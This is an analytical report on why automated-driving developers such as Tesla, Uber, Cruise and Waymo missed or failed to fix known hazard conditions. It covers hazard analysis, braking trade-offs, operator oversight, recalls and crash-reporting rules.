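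Hindsight bias also affects judgements of negligence. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city's precautions against flooding. About a quarter of those who judged in advance thought the city should take an extra precaution. More than half of those who learned that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking it.

Using only evidence of what people knew before a crash removes part of this bias. The fatal crash at Williston, for example, could not have influenced the 2011 study. But the choice of which older documents to look for can still be biased, because a person who knows that the crash involved a trailer will look for documents about trailers.

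A developer working in advance has to consider a much longer list of conditions. The list for the self-driving road sweeper had 87 potential conditions, some of which proved harmless. A condition can therefore be foreseeable and still be one of dozens that look equally urgent. This objection is strongest when a condition is judged foreseeable because it is common, since nearly any street scene would pass that test. The objection is weak when the condition was involved in an earlier fatal crash, which distinguishes it from the others on the list.

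Developers could have known about the conditions without a SOTIF standard. The 2011 study had already tested crossing traffic, recorded the failure and explained it without any of the later vocabulary. The first SOTIF document appeared in early 2019, after the crashes at Williston, Culver City, Tempe and Mountain View and only weeks before the one at Delray Beach, so it would be unfair to blame developers for not following its procedures earlier.

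### Knowing the condition and knowing the weakness

A developer can know that a condition exists without knowing that its own system handles it badly. The engineers' testimony about the Delray Beach crash covers both kinds of knowledge, and Ford's design choice reflects both for stopped vehicles. No public evidence shows that Cruise, before its San Francisco crash, had connected a collision in the next lane with a gap in its planner.

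The documents seldom show how likely the developer thought a crash was. Tesla's warnings give no frequencies. The Tempe estimate covers encounters with people crossing the road, most of which would have ended safely because the person had time to cross or the operator braked. To estimate the likelihood of a crash, a developer would also have needed to know how often its software mishandled such encounters.

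Uber had a way to check how well its software predicted the paths of people crossing midblock. Its operators could mark unusual behaviour by the car on a tablet, and its staff regularly reviewed video from the cameras. In its report, the NTSB does not say how many midblock crossings the operators marked, or whether anyone compared those crossings with the paths the software had predicted.

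## Why did the developers' analyses miss these conditions?

In the best-documented cases, the developers had already identified the condition but relied on a warning, a human supervisor or a limit on braking. Tesla's engineers knew that Autopilot could not detect cross traffic, Ford chose to have cruise control ignore stopped vehicles at highway speed, and Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing midblock. In other cases, such as when a pedestrian was thrown into a Cruise robotaxi's lane, there is no public evidence that anyone had considered the condition beforehand.

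Developers rarely publish their hazard analyses, so outsiders have to infer why those analyses missed a condition from investigators' findings, court testimony and the design of the software. In 2019, the NTSB counted 16 developers that had sent NHTSA a voluntary safety self-assessment, compared with 62 that held permits to test in California. Uber submitted its self-assessment in November 2018, eight months after the Tempe crash.

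A warning, a training exercise or a special rule in the code is good evidence that a developer had identified a condition, but the absence of all three is weak evidence that the developer had not, because the analysis may be confidential.

### Excluded on paper

A developer can remove a condition from its analysis by declaring it outside the operational design domain. This is reasonable if the car stays inside that domain. Tesla's published conditions for Autosteer excluded cross traffic, but the software still let drivers use it on the road at Delray Beach. Any analysis that assumed no cross traffic would have missed a condition that drivers could encounter while using Autosteer.

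By 2018, software in Uber's test cars could enforce part of their design domain. Operators could engage the system only on a route that Uber had mapped in advance, and the car kept checking its position against that map. Uber also excluded heavy rain and snow, but relied on the operators to follow that rule.

Checking a few mapped loops is much easier than checking every road a customer might use. But to keep Autosteer off roads with cross traffic, Tesla would mainly have needed to know the type of road, which does not require such detailed maps.

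An unenforced domain therefore explains the trailer crashes well, but it cannot explain Tempe, where the car was inside its design domain.

### Left to a human supervisor

Uber relied on its operators to handle whatever the software got wrong. They had to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal, and intervene in an emergency. The safety design therefore depended partly on operators paying attention, but Uber seldom checked whether they were.

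The company had reason to doubt that its operators were paying attention before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed video from the cars and caught 18 operators breaking its ban on mobile phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Managers checked the video infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, so more operators were probably using phones.

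The NTSB found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any video of the Tempe operator before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 44 mph to travel about 520 metres.

The estimated risk of the same software can depend heavily on the operator supervising it. Suppose the software mishandles five crossings in a way that only the operator can correct. If operators catch 99 percent of such errors, an average of 0.05 would go uncorrected. If they miss every error while looking down but catch the rest, and look down 34 percent of the time, as this operator did, the average would be 1.7.

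In September and October 2017, Uber also went from two operators per car to one. The second operator had sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made this task simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more test cars. The second operator could have noticed a hazard or a colleague watching television, though they were not a full-time lookout. The remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

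The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. Complacency may not fully explain it, though. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a press report that Uber's cars needed an intervention every one to three miles in the weeks before the crash. If that figure is right, failures were not rare across the fleet, although this operator had gone 19 minutes without one.

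### Missed hazards or needless braking

A car that brakes at every faint sign of danger will often brake for nothing, which can injure its occupants or cause a rear-end crash. Let *p* be the probability that a hazard is real, *H* the harm that braking would prevent and *F* the harm that needless braking would cause. Braking is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or:

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *H*)

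If a needless hard stop does one hundredth as much harm as hitting a pedestrian, the car should brake whenever the probability of a real hazard is above 1/101, or about 1 percent. A higher threshold might make the ride smoother but would be hard to justify on safety grounds.

Uber had some reason to worry about hard braking. In 25 of its 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many followed sudden braking, and a car that stops normally can also be hit from behind. Macrae also cites a press report that frequent braking and swerving had given an operator a mild concussion in late 2017.

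Comfort may also have played a part. According to other press reports that Macrae cites, Uber set a target in November 2017 of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and disabled emergency braking a few days later. Uber reportedly said it made the change for safety, because extreme manoeuvres could surprise other road users. The timing suggests a connection with the target but does not prove one.

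The risk of false alarms justifies Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking better than it justifies the rule against braking hard when that could only soften an impact. In Tempe, the software calculated that the car was on course to hit something, and it calculated the same thing again when the delay ended one second later. The second result made a brief sensor error much less likely, which strengthened the case for braking.

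After the crash, Uber removed the delay and allowed braking force to build four times as fast. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. This is limited evidence that the earlier restrictions were unnecessary, because Uber was by then testing at no more than 25 mph, and a slower car has more time to confirm a hazard.

Makers of production cars face the same choice. NHTSA cited a low demonstrated hazard when it closed its investigation of unexpected braking in Teslas. That finding applies to the cars as Tesla had tuned them, so it does not show that more sensitive braking would also be safe. The investigation had been open since 2022, and the burden of such an investigation gives manufacturers a reason to avoid false braking even when tolerating some of it would be safer overall.

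A deliberate trade-off is the explanation with the strongest public evidence. Uber and Ford told the NTSB that they had restricted braking because of false alarms, and the same concern had appeared in the 2011 industry study of crossing traffic.

### Gaps between components

Two components can each work as intended and still be dangerous together. When Uber's classifier changed an object's label from "vehicle" to "bicycle", the new label could be an improvement, but the change made path prediction discard the object's earlier positions. Engineers would have missed this problem if they had scored the classifier only on how often its labels were right and tested path prediction only on objects with stable labels.

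Uber's tests are not public, so it is unknown whether its engineers worked this way. Macrae cites a press report that several teams were working on the car with limited coordination, which would make such a gap more likely.

Waymo's school bus recall is better evidence for this explanation because, according to Waymo, an update to prediction changed the effect of an older rule about priority vehicles. An analysis of the update alone could easily have missed this effect.

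### Looking for broken parts

Traditional safety analysis examines the effects of component failures. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) write in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* that it typically leaves out hazards that arise without a fault. They classified more than 2,500 disengagements (events in which a test car's automation was switched off) from California's 2021 reports. Functional insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as faults did, so an analysis limited to faults would have covered only about one in six of the disengagements attributed to either cause.

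The figures may be unreliable because companies write the reports themselves, and some give very little detail. The ratio also does not show how much harm each type of problem causes, because it is based on disengagements rather than crashes.

This explanation does not fit Uber well, because its operators also reported cars behaving badly when nothing had broken. It is harder to determine what the company did with those reports.

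### Who was responsible for safety?

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people, but it had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. At the Tempe centre, 16 supervisors oversaw 254 operators and 40 cars.

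The NTSB concluded that this weak safety culture had contributed to the crash, particularly through poor oversight of operators. A safety division might still have missed the relabelling problem, because finding it required someone to ask how a change of label affected the predicted path. But without a safety plan, no department was clearly responsible for asking that question.

Macrae, who studies organisational risk at Nottingham University Business School, examined 48 documents on the crash. He sorts the sources of risk into five groups:

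- structural, such as software errors that spread quickly from one function to the next
- organisational, such as the missing safety plan and the loss of the second operator
- technological, such as the braking restrictions
- epistemic, meaning gaps in what the company knew about its own system
- cultural, such as pressure to accumulate miles and a reluctance to hear concerns.

The epistemic group is the most directly relevant to missed conditions. According to press reports cited by Macrae, Uber took days to review some serious near misses, and a manager warned that the fleet was too large for the staff who analysed its data. Uber had also reportedly disbanded a team that tested the cars in difficult situations. New software could go onto public roads without first passing a defined set of track tests.

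Many crossings that the software mishandled would also have been easy to overlook, because the pedestrian would have walked clear of the car. Macrae reports that police calculated Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to clear the car's path, which would have taken a third of a second at Green's estimate of her walking speed. If she had started crossing slightly earlier, the software could have made the same errors without hitting anyone. Uber would then have found the errors only by comparing the path the software predicted with the one she took.

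Macrae calls his framework provisional, and his study is more useful for suggesting what to look for than for proving what caused the crash. Of his 48 documents, 23 are press reports, and many of his claims about culture rest on them. He also studied only one company, after a fatal crash, so he could not test whether developers with better records had the same weaknesses.

The published reviews of Cruise contain less about how the company analysed hazards. In its report, Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an adversarial attitude towards regulators for how Cruise acted after the crash. These findings are only indirect evidence about Cruise's engineering.

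Cruise's software responded differently to frontal and side impacts, which shows that the company had considered what a car should do after a collision. But the published accounts describe no check for a person underneath the car before it moved again.

### Could a systematic analysis have found the Tempe problem?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a method for finding unsafe behaviour in a system, even when all the parts are working. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson described it in a 2012 book, and by 2017 researchers had applied it to an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks. Uber could therefore have used it before March 2018.

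The analyst begins with the losses to prevent, then draws the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it wrongly, give it too early or too late, or apply it for too long or too short a time. The analyst then works out what could lead to each unsafe command. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* adds a fifth step, naming the triggering conditions.

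The table applies these steps to a person pushing a bicycle across a road midblock at night. It uses only the design of Uber's software and the hazards that Uber's operator training already covered.

| Step | Entry for Tempe | Does the relabelling problem surface? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Losses and hazards | Death or injury; the car gets too close to a pedestrian | No |
| 2. Control structure | Perception sends labels and positions to path prediction, which sends paths to the planner, which commands the brakes; an operator supervises | Only if the diagram shows perception and path prediction separately |
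| 3. Unsafe commands | The planner does not brake for the person, or brakes too late | No, but the one-second delay does |
| 4. Loss scenarios | The planner does not brake because a new label has erased the person's earlier positions and the predicted path is wrong | Yes, if someone taking part knows that rule |
| 5. Triggering conditions | A person with a bicycle, a partial view or poor light makes the label change | The analyst can now link the problem to a scene |

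The delay is easy to find because it matches the question about commands that come too late. The relabelling problem is harder to find because an analyst who drew perception and path prediction as one box could write "the predicted path is wrong" and stop there. Drawing them as separate boxes would naturally lead the analyst to ask what passes between them and what happens when it changes, which a prediction engineer could have answered quickly.

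The fourth step normally distinguishes between a flaw in a controller's rules and a flaw in its picture of the world. The German researchers found this distinction unnecessary for the computers in their example, because both kinds of flaw had the same possible causes. It would have been useful in Tempe, where the braking delay was a flaw in the rules and the lost positions gave the planner a false picture, so correcting one would not have corrected the other.

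The researchers also considered two cases, one where a pedestrian has been in the car's lane for some time and one where the pedestrian enters it suddenly. Herzberg fits neither case well, because she was in view for 5.6 seconds but reached the car's lane only in the last second or two. An analyst who classed her as a sudden entry could have concluded that the car had little time to respond, and never asked what the software had done in the preceding four seconds.

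This worked example has the advantage of hindsight, since it starts with the scene that caused the crash.

### How complete are such analyses?

No study measures what share of all triggering conditions STPA finds, because nobody knows the total. The German study shows how quickly the work grows, even for a single hazard. It derived 103 loss scenarios from the hazard of getting too close to a pedestrian. After excluding those caused by faults, it linked the remaining 55 to 18 triggering conditions. Some conditions applied to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had up to 14 possible conditions.

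Even those 18 were a simplified selection. The researchers used only four conditions for rain and dirt, for example, although ISO 21448 suggests separating sleet, hail, fog and several kinds of snow. They concluded that whether anyone can adequately check how thorough an STPA is remains an open question.

They also warn that overlooking one kind of dangerous behaviour means missing every scenario that would have followed from it. Their own example leaves out what the Cruise robotaxi did, which was to stop and then drive off with a person underneath. The example covers a car that fails to stop for a pedestrian in its lane and one that leaves its lane towards a pedestrian.

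Testing also misses some errors. Fu and colleagues identified 16 types of wrong output from disengagement reports and road videos, including wrong labels and wrong predicted paths. When they ran three driving systems through 11 simulated scenarios, only seven of the 16 types appeared. The weather was always clear and the traffic lights were always green, so more varied scenarios would probably have exposed more types.

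Two teams working separately could roughly estimate how many conditions they had both missed. Suppose one finds 40 conditions, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's conditions. If it has also found half of all conditions, the total is about 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so both have missed about ten. The true number would be higher if both teams tended to overlook the same conditions, which engineers with similar training might well do.

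### Prototypes are expected to fail

Developers can reply that no analysis finds everything, and that road testing exists to reveal what it missed. On this view, the software's failure to recognise Herzberg was an ordinary prototype error, and the operator was there to catch it. The NTSB largely agreed on both points.

But it also found that the danger of a prototype's errors depends on the other layers of protection. Uber had weakened several of them by switching off the Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it, removing the second operator and rarely checking the remaining one. A developer that expects its software to fail has more reason to keep an independent braking system.

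Fu and colleagues' simulations give some support to this point by showing that a less advanced system can catch something a better one misses. The most capable of their three driving systems detected a crossing cyclist only after the cyclist had passed through the car's path, while a simpler system designed for parking tracked the cyclist earlier. The two ran in separate simulations and neither controlled the car, so the result does not show that combining them would prevent a crash.

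The prototype argument does not apply to Tesla and Ford, which had sold their systems to the public. They defended themselves by saying they had told drivers to supervise. Drivers accepted that responsibility, and several were badly distracted or, in Philadelphia, drunk. But customers get no three-week training course and have no supervisor. Their attention is also likely to weaken as the system improves and fails less often.

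Developers could already consult published guidance on supervision three years before the Tempe crash. SAE's March 2015 guidelines for testing automated vehicles on public roads set no performance standards, but they included advice on how to train and oversee test drivers.

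## Why did known conditions cause further crashes?

Known conditions caused further crashes mainly because companies either changed something other than the step that had failed or corrected that step for only one version of the scene. After Williston, Tesla changed how its cars alerted drivers but not how they detected crossing trucks. Waymo's cars still passed stopped school buses after the company corrected the faulty decision behind many of its earlier violations. Its cars were also driving more, which could explain some of the later violations, but the public data are too limited to show how many.

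| Condition | What the company changed | What the change addressed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing trailer (Tesla, 2016) | Earlier hands-on-wheel alerts | The driver's attention | Delray Beach crash, 2019 |
| Emergency scenes (Tesla, from 2018) | Detection of flashing lights (2021), recall (2023) | Lights after dark, then the driver's attention | 20 crashes of updated cars by May 2024 |
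| Person under the car (Cruise, 2023) | Response after a collision | The decision to pull over | Programme ended before driverless service resumed |
| Stopped school bus (Waymo, 2025) | Priority given to clearing the way | One reason for setting off again | More violations, new inquiry in November 2026 |

### Crossing trailers

After the Williston crash, Tesla shortened the time that drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before an alert, according to the NTSB's 2017 report. In September 2016, Elon Musk said that an update giving radar a larger role would very likely have prevented the Williston death. Tesla's engineers later testified that the company had made no changes for crossing traffic before the Delray Beach crash. Musk's statement and the engineers' testimony could both be accurate, since Musk may have expected a general improvement to help with trailers even though nobody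 had designed it for them.

The earlier alerts could not have helped at Delray Beach because Autosteer had not been on long enough to trigger one. A remedy that relied on the driver would have needed to work within a few seconds, for example by using a camera to check where the driver was looking.

### The 2023 Autopilot recall

Tesla's 2021 software update addressed detection by using flashing lights as a cue. In the December 2023 recall of about two million cars, Tesla described the problem as controls that might not prevent driver misuse, according to NHTSA. The remedy, as described, was meant to make warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion, in which a driver is unsure whether Autosteer is on, but it included nothing to help a car detect a stopped fire truck.

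NHTSA had reasons to focus on drivers. It had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role. It also found that Autopilot encouraged more driver confidence than competing systems, because it was easy to switch on and took more control of the car. In just over half of the frontal crashes for which the agency could measure visibility, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, long enough for most attentive drivers to respond. In the rest, drivers had less time, and earlier detection by the car could have mattered more.

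When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. The agency cited crashes of cars that already had the update, and counted 20 of them in a letter to Tesla the following month. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, which drivers could easily reverse.

Twenty crashes cannot show whether the crash rate had changed unless the distance those cars had driven on Autopilot is also known. NHTSA had published no conclusion by late 2025. Even a favourable conclusion would mainly show that drivers were paying more attention, because that was the recall's aim.

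### Cruise's remedy

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023, a month after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. It changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar collision. This addressed the clearest error in the crash, pulling over, but not the planner's failure to account for the risk that a collision in the next lane might throw someone into the car's path.

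California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, and the company never resumed carrying passengers without a human driver. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi programme in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand it. Cruise therefore never tested the remedy in the driverless service where the original failure had occurred.

### School buses after the update

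Waymo announced improvements more than once. In October 2025, when NHTSA opened its first school bus inquiry, the company said it had "already developed and implemented improvements" and planned more for its next release, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*

That same month, Waymo's engineers were analysing why its cars were passing stopped school buses at a higher rate, and found that cars were setting off again to avoid blocking the bus. On 30 October, an internal safety committee decided to correct this without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed the new software in stages between 5 and 17 November. The update was meant to keep cars stopped for a school bus with its signals on, even if they were blocking its way.

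Topka of NHTSA asked Waymo in an email whether it had developed a fix and planned to file a recall. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after it finished updating the cars.

Austin's school district wrote on 20 November that five incidents that month had followed Waymo's software updates. These incidents are weak evidence that the finished update failed to fix the problem, because the latest of the 19 violations the district had counted by then was on 14 November, three days before the rollout ended. The 20th violation, on 1 December, is stronger evidence. The district pointed out that it came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

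By late January, the district had documented at least 24 cases, according to RTTNews' *NTSB Probes Waymo Robotaxis After Reports Of Illegally Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). That is five more in roughly seven school weeks, or 0.7 a week, down from 1.5 a week before the update. At the old rate, we would expect about ten or eleven violations in that time, and if violations occur independently, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of five or fewer. The update probably reduced violations in Austin, but it did not stop them.

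Atlanta's figures are harder to interpret. *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reported six cases since May, the latest on 11 November. Education Week later reported nine, but that count does not show whether the other three happened before or after the update.

NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, on 6 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the notice refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and that the total is not public. Most of the incidents came after 17 November 2025. NHTSA wants to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The query is not a finding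 that the remedy failed.

According to The Straits Times, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. A citation requires someone to record the violation, so cars may have passed buses without being cited. Schools were also closed for much of the summer.

### How a fix can fail

Engineers can fix one cause of a dangerous outcome and leave others. Waymo's update removed one reason for a car to set off beside a stopped school bus, but in Austin on 12 January 2026, a car did so because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer.

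The same problem lasted longer with construction zones. NHTSA's 2024 inquiry into Waymo covered cars that entered construction zones or hit gates and chains. *US Regulator Closes Probe Into Waymo Vehicles* (Asianet Newsable, 2025) reports that the agency closed the inquiry in July 2025 after two recalls. The recalls addressed the utility pole and gates and chains, but not construction zones.

In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June, according to the recall report published by NHTSA (2026). In November, California barred the cars from its freeways after more of them entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall because its cars could enter a closed lane and keep going.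 It was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The June and November problems may have different software causes, but both pose the same danger to road workers.

A fix can also pass its tests because they are too close to the original case. Engineers often replay recorded sensor data through new software, as Uber did after Tempe, which shows whether the software now recognises the danger. But once the new software brakes or waits, the recording no longer shows what the car would have encountered next. A Waymo car that used to wait beside a bus for five seconds might now wait for a minute, while other drivers pass it and children cross in front of it.

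Simulation can supply those missing events, but engineers have to choose which ones to simulate. For example, a school bus stop scene could vary in the car's direction, whether the road is divided, whether the stop arm is in view, whether other traffic passes, and whether a child is crossing. With two options for each, these five features give 2⁵ = 32 scenes, only one of which is the recorded case. Waymo reported "successful validation" of its update but did not describe the tests in its recall report.

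Some remedies leave the decision to a person. Tesla's recall relied on drivers to notice what the car had missed, and Waymo's cars can request help from a remote worker. Suppose a car requests help at one in every 50 stopped school buses, and the worker wrongly allows it to proceed in one of every 100 of those cases. The worker's errors alone would cause one violation per 5,000 stopped buses, even if the software handled every other bus correctly.

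Outsiders also have few ways to check whether a fix worked, because Waymo owns the cars, the software and the driving data. Austin's school district could check the November update only because its buses had cameras, and no comparable camera records a robotaxi entering a closed freeway lane. Regulators can demand company data, but much of what they receive is confidential.

### Learning from another company's crash

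The NTSB's recommendations are the most public way for one company to learn from another's crash. In 2017, after the Williston crash, the board asked six carmakers to restrict their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Another Tesla drove under a trailer between then and February 2020. By that date, five of the carmakers had replied but Tesla had not, according to Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman at the time.

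After the Tempe crash, NTSB (2019) recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated vehicles on public roads, and evaluate whether each plan had adequate safeguards. It asked Arizona to require companies applying to test to submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application before granting a permit.

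NHTSA (2020) declined to require the self-assessments. It replied that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate them, and that voluntary disclosure was the "best and quickest way" to improve transparency and safety. It asked the NTSB to classify this reply as acceptable.

NHTSA's objection is a reasonable argument against grading the assessments, but a weaker one against collecting them. Uber had no safety plan, and a regulator could have discovered that without a scoring system. These recommendations also dealt with how companies manage risk, so engineers at other companies had to read the crash report itself to learn that giving a pedestrian a new label could erase the pedestrian's earlier positions.

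NHTSA's crash-reporting order provides more data but less explanation. Since June 2021, companies have had to report certain crashes in which driving automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. In June 2025, the agency relaxed the rules. Companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing, and they have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. A fall in reports since then could reflect the new rules rather than safer cars.

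The order also leaves out near misses, so a company does not have to report a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from a media report. In its 2024 inquiry into Waymo, the agency identified 367 incidents, of which 109 were crashes. A crash count would have missed the other 258, or 70 percent of the total.

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others report close calls, and it publishes the reports without names. The US aviation regulator can also order every operator of an aircraft type to make the same repair. US robotaxi and driver-assistance companies have no equivalent shared collection of close calls.

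The comparison with aviation has limits, because many airlines fly the same aircraft, while a fault in Waymo's software may not exist in Tesla's. But both companies' cars can encounter the same situations, so a record of how a school bus, its stop arm and the surrounding traffic were arranged would let another company test its own software.

### Could more driving explain the repeats?

Incidents involving a known condition can increase even as the software improves, if cars encounter the condition more often. The number of incidents is the number of encounters multiplied by the share that the cars mishandle. If encounters double and that share falls by 40 percent, incidents still rise by 20 percent, because 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

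Waymo was growing quickly. It had about 1,500 vehicles in July 2025, and its December recall covered 3,067, although the two figures may not include exactly the same cars. NHTSA (2025) reasoned that other incidents like the one in Atlanta had probably already happened, because Waymo was driving two million miles a week.

The periods before and after the update also differ in length. Austin had about 13 school weeks between the start of term and 17 November 2025, and about 35 between that date and NHTSA's new inquiry. If those periods apply to the agency's whole count, an even split of incidents would mean that the weekly rate fell by 63 percent after the update, while a 95 percent share after the update would mean that it rose about sevenfold. "A majority" after the update therefore shows that the problem continued, but not whether it became more or less frequent.

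*US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (Republic World, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and do better than human drivers. If this means 3,000 stopped buses a week, the cars would encounter 60,000 in the roughly 20 school weeks from the end of March to early November 2026. When no violations occur in *n* independent encounters, a common rule puts the upper limit of the true violation rate at about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence, which here is one violation per 20,000 buses.

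That limit holds only if every violation leads to a citation. If only one in four does, the limit rises to one per 5,000. It would rise further if Waymo's "encounters" include buses that were moving or had their signals off.

To settle the question, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses with active signals Waymo's cars encountered under each software version, and how many they passed. Video from the buses could show how many violations were missing from the company's logs. If the share of buses passed fell after November 2025 and kept falling, the increase in driving would explain much of the later count of violations. If the share stayed level, the update had left an important cause unfixed.

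Nothing in the engineers' testimony suggests that Tesla's cars had become better at handling crossing trucks by the time of the second trailer crash. The company's growing fleet made another such encounter more likely, but the increase in driving is a poor explanation for the crash.
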